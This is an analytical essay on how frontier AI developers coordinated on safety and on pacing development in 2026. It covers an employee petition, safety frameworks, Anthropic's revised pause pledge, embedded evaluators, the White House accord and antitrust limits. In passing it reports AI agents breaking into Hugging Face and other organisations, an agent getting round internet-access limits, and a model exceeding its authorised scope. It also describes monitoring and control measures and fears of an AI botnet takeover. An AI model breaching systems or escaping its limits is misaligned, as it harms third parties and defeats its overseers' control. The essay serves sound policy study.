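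The largest public statement by people who build AI, the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, appeared on 28 July 2026. According to the newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the petition first says that AI could make the future much better but might not, then that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the rest of the argument, which is that capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

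The letter therefore asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It does not ask for a pause, but it says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

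A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, or nearly one in four. The programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. Two years earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a letter asking companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill.

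The growth from 13 signatures to more than a thousand is less dramatic than it looks, because the 2024 letter criticised the signatories' employers and the 2026 letter had their support. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the 2026 letter, and Axios quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company helped shape the wording. Most employees of OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore sign without defying their employer, though the anonymous signatories apparently saw some risk or preferred privacy.

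The seventy people who added comments disagreed about a good deal. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a careful plan to a panicked one.

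They also differed over who should act. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the arrangements voluntarily, before the government became involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments and called for binding regulation at once. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many plans for a slowdown would put AI in too few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced, whereas Michael Thiessen of Google saw China as willing to cooperate. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to move more of their effort into safety, and did not take slowing down to mean less research.

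The signatories therefore share a worry and a vocabulary more than a plan. Many of them blame competition for the pace of AI development, and some include their own employer in the complaint. Swante Scholz, for example, wrote that he worried Google was contributing to the race. Their willingness to say this under their own names, alongside people at rival companies, is a real step for the profession.

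The letter may also have changed what researchers know about one another. Schulman signed partly because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once everyone saw that the others wanted it too. In the threshold models described earlier, some people act only once enough others have joined, and such people can now see who has signed. An earlier letter had the same purpose. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote it when the American military was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on its use of AI, and it said the pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* adds that their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

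That contrast is a good reason not to infer a company's intentions from its employees' signatures. "Pacing the Frontier" binds no company to do anything, and because it asks a government to act, the signatories' employers give up nothing for now. The signatories are also a self-selected group. Google's parent company has well over 150,000 employees, so its 191 signatories are about one in a thousand, though most of the others don't build AI. The list doesn't show how many frontier researchers read the letter and declined to sign. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the request was for tools to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. People can support this without agreeing that a slowdown is necessary now, or that they would accept a smaller bonus when it is.

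### Predictions

If shared practice matters, researchers who change jobs will bring their safety standards with them. A company that hires many researchers from a developer with a given precaution should adopt it sooner than a similar company that hires elsewhere, even when neither customers nor the law require it. The prediction is wrong if companies adopt precautions only in response to sales, regulation and competitors' moves, or if researchers who change jobs take up their new employer's standards within a few months and stop defending the old ones.

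If researchers share a common safety standard, they should criticise poor safety work at their own company as well as at rivals. Much of the criticism inside a company will be private, so a fair test would need confidential surveys or records of internal objections. If staff objected only to competitors' poor work, loyalty to their company would explain their behaviour better than a common standard.

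Practices that are part of researchers' everyday work, such as reporting failed tests or leaving a model's reasoning alone, are likely to hold up better under competition than restraint on release dates, which executives control. If developers dropped these research practices just as readily when they became hard to maintain, that would count against this account.

If the account is right, then when managers override a standard that staff had stated beforehand, some staff will protest, resign or set up an organisation to defend it, even if this costs them money. The account would be wrong about AI developers if managers repeatedly overrode such standards and nearly everyone stayed on without objecting.

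## Safety promises made by single companies

Employees can defend a safety standard, but managers decide whether the company keeps to it. Some companies have announced that decision in advance, for instance by promising to stop training if their safeguards are not ready. Rivals don't have to copy such a promise, but it may still influence them. They learn what the company intends, and customers and recruits can use the promise as a standard for comparing developers. If breaking the promise would harm the company, it also changes what the company will do.

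In the assurance game described earlier, if developer A makes a binding promise to be careful, its rival B will be careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would exploit that promise, so A would do better to bind itself to do whatever B does, provided A can see what B has done.

B also needs a reason to believe A. The promise has to be specific enough that outsiders can tell whether A broke it, someone has to be able to check, and A has to lose something if it is caught. B learns little from a promise to do what A would have done anyway.

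Amodei's story about recruits is an example of a standard for comparison. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He worries that candidates mention a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters in recruiting. He adds that a company that stays at the frontier to set an example encourages others to race as well as to be careful.

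### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

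*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies met 53% of the indicators on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

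All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. They did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible, because 11 companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators.

This pattern fits the prediction that developers take most care over precautions that customers can see. The support is weak, though, because the study counted only published evidence. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero.

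The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. More careful companies therefore seem to have joined first, contrary to what the chemical industry's experience would suggest. But the order may reflect whom the White House approached first, and the study has no measurements from before the companies signed.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty of them agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below those levels. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie levels of model capability to required safeguards. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had not published one, including the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency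 Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025.

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) credits it with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. The timing is consistent with this claim, but the British government was also asking leading developers for such policies that autumn.

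*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Some of the best marks went to companies behind the frontier, possibly because they face less pressure to carry out what they write.

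The promise to stop became weaker in the frameworks. No company scored above 50% for a clear commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

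The table sets two parts of these ratings beside the White House scores.

| Company | 2023 commitments, judged on public evidence | Framework: treatment of risk | Framework: governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 38% | 35% |
| Google | 77% | 27% | 12% |
| Meta | 67% | 20% | 15% |
| xAI | did not sign | 5% | 16% |

Google's scores differ most. It published much evidence that it had kept the 2023 commitments, but its framework had little about who makes decisions and who can challenge them. Stelling and colleagues stress that they rated documents, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down.

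### Keeping to a published policy

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses added very little risk, then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders would probably not have learned of the lapses otherwise, but the company was judging its own compliance and rewriting its own rule. An outside reviewer is now supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

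Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. It reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to be at least as good as paid outsiders at finding flaws in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said this requirement was not "much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. It added that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

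OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could have avoided the extra work by calling the evidence inconclusive, so its safety framework probably had some effect. But the company was already rewriting the framework by August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new version.

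California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which is less than a millionth of the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI describes its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Breaking one of those voluntary promises may therefore carry no legal penalty.

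### Clauses about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

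These conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards rate 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk might not prevent this, because the rival's model would already have made much of the harm possible.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic's policy at the time also allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

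In theory such clauses, like A's promise to copy B, could discourage carelessness. But if OpenAI weakened its safeguards, a careless rival would lose little except the advantage of being less strict, and most of the extra danger would fall on the public. The clauses also let the least careful developer free all the others from their promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards collectively.

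### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. It removed that promise in Version 3.0, released in February 2026.

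Anthropic gave several reasons when it announced the change. It said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, so it could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing RAND's view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

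The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), blames a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the industry's pace, and the careful one could no longer contribute to safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, the company more bluntly cited "heightened competition".

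Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
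- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic promises to wait when waiting would lose it little ground or when everyone else is already careful. It does not promise to wait in a close race with a careless rival, the case that most worries people who fear a race. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks other developers already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

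Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some conclude that safety promises from any AI company are worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The critics are right that the change makes later promises harder to believe. Anthropic says it implemented the earlier safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and it dropped the pledge before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been very expensive. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for cases where rivals were careless. Investors did not obviously punish the company, which reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading nine months later. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly, and the pledge would have had little influence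 on rivals anyway if they did not believe it.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies did hold back later that year. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Axios, Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks and covered trial-and-error training of OpenAI's latest models before deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The clearest figure for the added burden comes from Constantin, who reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which continues after the pause.

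OpenAI paused some of its work again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that got round limits on its internet access on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

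By 28 September OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision may have hurt OpenAI less than it first appeared. The company published a safety report on a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year.

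Anthropic's first pause also followed breaches by its own models. On 30 July it disclosed that they had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber tests and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

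Anthropic announced a broader delay on 30 November. It moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models can work on their successors. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", though the news reports give no amount. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. In January it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress.

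There is little evidence that one company's pause led another to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in August, but each had its own incident to deal with. In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The first reports of Anthropic's November delay mention no rival matching it, but they appeared too soon to show whether any would. OpenAI did promise to match Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, but that pledge required no delay.

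This is some evidence against the prediction that developers become more willing to hold back when they see a rival do so. The test is weak because most of the pauses were short and the companies could see little of one another's training.

### A shared danger or the company's own

An accident exposes a company to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so pausing to fix the cause can be in its own interest. Self-interest could explain OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's first one. Each followed a failure in the company's own systems, and OpenAI went ahead with its largest run within weeks. It could also explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers will not want a model that exceeds its instructions.

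But an accident can also change what managers believe about the shared danger. According to Axios, Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. A company with both motives would behave much as OpenAI did.

Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for an example of a developer holding back out of concern for a shared risk. Amodei said no known or suspected incident prompted it, and the written policy did not obviously require it, since Anthropic had no clear lead. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the delay turns out to have harmed Anthropic more than the company could have expected to benefit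 from it, it will count against the prediction that developers hold back only for a private reward.

However, Anthropic may also have acted out of self-interest. It had been listed on the stock market for 11 days, and an accident so soon after listing would have been especially damaging. It used the time partly to protect its model weights from theft, which also protects its business. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, and that at other times circumstances force it to act in ways that are hard to see from outside.

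A clearer case would be a company that paused after a rival's accident when its own tests had found nothing wrong. By the end of November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported unplanned or forbidden actions by their models during tests, so none of the four could still be such a case.

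## Joint agreements on pace, standards and audits

Anthropic's rivals had no say when it dropped its pledge to pause. A joint agreement would give them a say in such decisions, and could make each company's precautions depend on those of the others. Its value depends on what it requires, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks it. The table describes the main arrangements among AI developers as of early December 2026.

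| Arrangement | What developers do, or would do | Who checks | After a breach | Carried out so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | Share information about dangers | No outsider | No known penalty | Members share information, but outsiders can't see how much |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access like an employee's | The evaluators | Evaluators can publish what they find | In place at Anthropic, with a narrower version at OpenAI |
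| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Follow common standards for tests and incident reports | Auditors it certifies | Undecided | Planned |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls and have them audited | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
| A joint limit on speed | Delay more capable models | Undecided | Undecided | Proposed |

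### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse models, and new capabilities that could be dangerous.

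The individualist account predicts this sort of sharing. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so a warning protects the whole industry and reveals little of commercial value. News of a dangerous new capability is more sensitive, because rivals can also learn from it how far the developer has got. Outsiders can't see what members share, so they can't check whether companies disclose dangerous capabilities as readily as ways around safeguards.

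xAI was the only major American developer outside the Forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that the pace could exceed people's ability to control the results. He also argued that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a badly aligned group of models might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

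Amodei had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models can, and that an extra year or two of research on them would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
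2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The order fits the pacing models described earlier, because developers can't keep to a joint limit unless they can tell whether the others are keeping to it. The plan also fits the prediction that companies will make conditional promises about restraint more often than about other safety work. Anthropic offered to give outsiders access whatever its rivals did, but left limits on speed to a joint agreement. Its delay in November was an exception, because Anthropic didn't wait for other developers.

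The replies came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI as part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman agreed an hour and a half later that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. That evening, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

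Of the three, only Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he described pacing as progress that is still rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". Musk soon qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

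David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend the rules in their own favour. Both companies have since held back some work, but neither has publicly committed to a long-term pace.

### Evaluators inside the companies

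Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The choice was awkward because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

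Anthropic made a stronger arrangement in October with METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

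Anthropic has two lower tiers for other evaluators. Members of the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish freely. Members of the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will look for signs that training rewarded such behaviour, try to provoke it, search records of internal use for attempts, and test whether monitors could spot it in a model's reasoning.

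Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI gives each team the access its assessment needs, which is less than an employee has. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI presented these agreements as meeting its promises under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

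Altman's quick promise therefore supports the threshold models, in which one company's move leads the next to follow, but what OpenAI had delivered two months later supports them less. METR's presence at both companies may help close the gap, because METR can compare their practices from the inside, and structural accounts predict that precautions will spread through such shared links.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a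 bank to change, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish what it finds.

Publication may be enough to expose a developer that neglects its own safety policy. It would be less useful for policing a joint slowdown, because rivals would need to hear of a breach quickly. A four-month assessment that ends in two reports, like Apollo's, is better suited to checking how a company works than to catching a secret training run.

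### A standards authority on the brokers' model

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of a proposal that Hassabis published in July 2026. He wanted a body to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. AI companies would pay for it, the American government would back it, and independent experts would make up most of its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. The rules would cover open and foreign models at the frontier, but not start-ups or university projects.

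Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, but three features give it power over them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. It can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves most changes to its rules.

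OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The three had wanted federal oversight. Citing The Information, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

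The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had apparently not done so by early December. Its enforcement powers were still undecided in the last detailed reports. Without government backing, it would be easier to ignore than FINRA, because a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. Large customers or insurers could make leaving expensive by insisting on certification, and Hassabis expects companies to value the prestige of being important enough to test. But the authority would lack the federal regulator that the nuclear operators' inspection body could turn to when a utility ignored it. It might also adopt only rules that its members already meet, as trade bodies that lobby tend to do.

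Amodei had argued in June for a stricter approach, in which a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration would have legal power to block unsafe models. The leaders of these companies therefore agree more on outside testing than on who should make the final decision.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest agreement so far. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure problems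 get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The text had no dates, but administration officials set some when they met the companies on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for monitoring models, so that they don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways | Agreed |
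| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. The reported wording doesn't specify whether the six companies will share one minimum standard or each write its own, and it doesn't require them to publish the auditors' findings.

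Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. Damaged relations may be serious for companies that want government contracts and permits for data centres, but that risk depends on whether this president or the next one cares whether companies comply.

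According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. One would expect this of a voluntary code that has to suit every signatory. xAI signed alongside Anthropic despite having a much weaker safety framework, which fits the prediction that codes without penalties attract weak performers as readily as careful ones. But any company would have found it awkward to refuse an invitation from the president, so signing is weak evidence that a company wanted to join.

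The experts WBOI quotes disagree about the approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord leaves room for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risks.

The accord doesn't change the race directly, because it sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, developers who spent more on safety without such a limit also went faster, which offset part of the benefit.

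About two months after the accord, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of a second set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the ten principles after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. They commit developers to a "human-centred approach", which is so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

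### Proposals for a speed limit

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, contains the most detailed proposals for limiting the pace of AI development. By then he was asking for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argued that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

The law would apply only to frontier developers. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an expert agency could extend the wait. Developers could keep using their older models during the wait, so research would be delayed by less than the full period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

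Regulators could also stop a company from training or releasing a model if its capabilities passed certain levels without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't propose what the levels should be. The experiments on uncertain thresholds described earlier suggest that cooperation is fragile when nobody knows where the danger begins.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

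Companies could in principle agree on a waiting period among themselves without a new law. In the United States, antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. A court would probably reason about a joint slowdown as follows:

1. Section 1 covers agreements. A company that delays a model on its own has agreed nothing with a rival, so the section doesn't apply. Nor does it stop a company from inviting evaluators in.
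2. Competitors who agree to produce less are restricting output. If all the bakers in a town agreed to bake fewer loaves, bread would become scarcer and dearer. If AI developers agreed to release models later, customers would wait longer for better ones, and the developers would be under less pressure to cut the price of the old ones.
3. If the agreement does nothing except restrict output, it is illegal "per se", and the court won't consider whether it did any good. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

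The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement in the first category. An agreement judged under the rule of reason may also fail. In 1978, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and said that such arguments belonged with Congress. The claim that AI developers must slow down because competition makes them careless sounds similar.

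A company that loses an antitrust case brought by those it harmed normally pays them three times their losses. Courts also generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so a developer that honored the agreement couldn't sue another for breaking it.

Two existing laws protect some kinds of cooperation, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies can limit their liability to actual damages. The act could cover joint safety tests, but it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats and defences. It might cover a warning about a hacking tool, but probably not a joint study of deceptive models.

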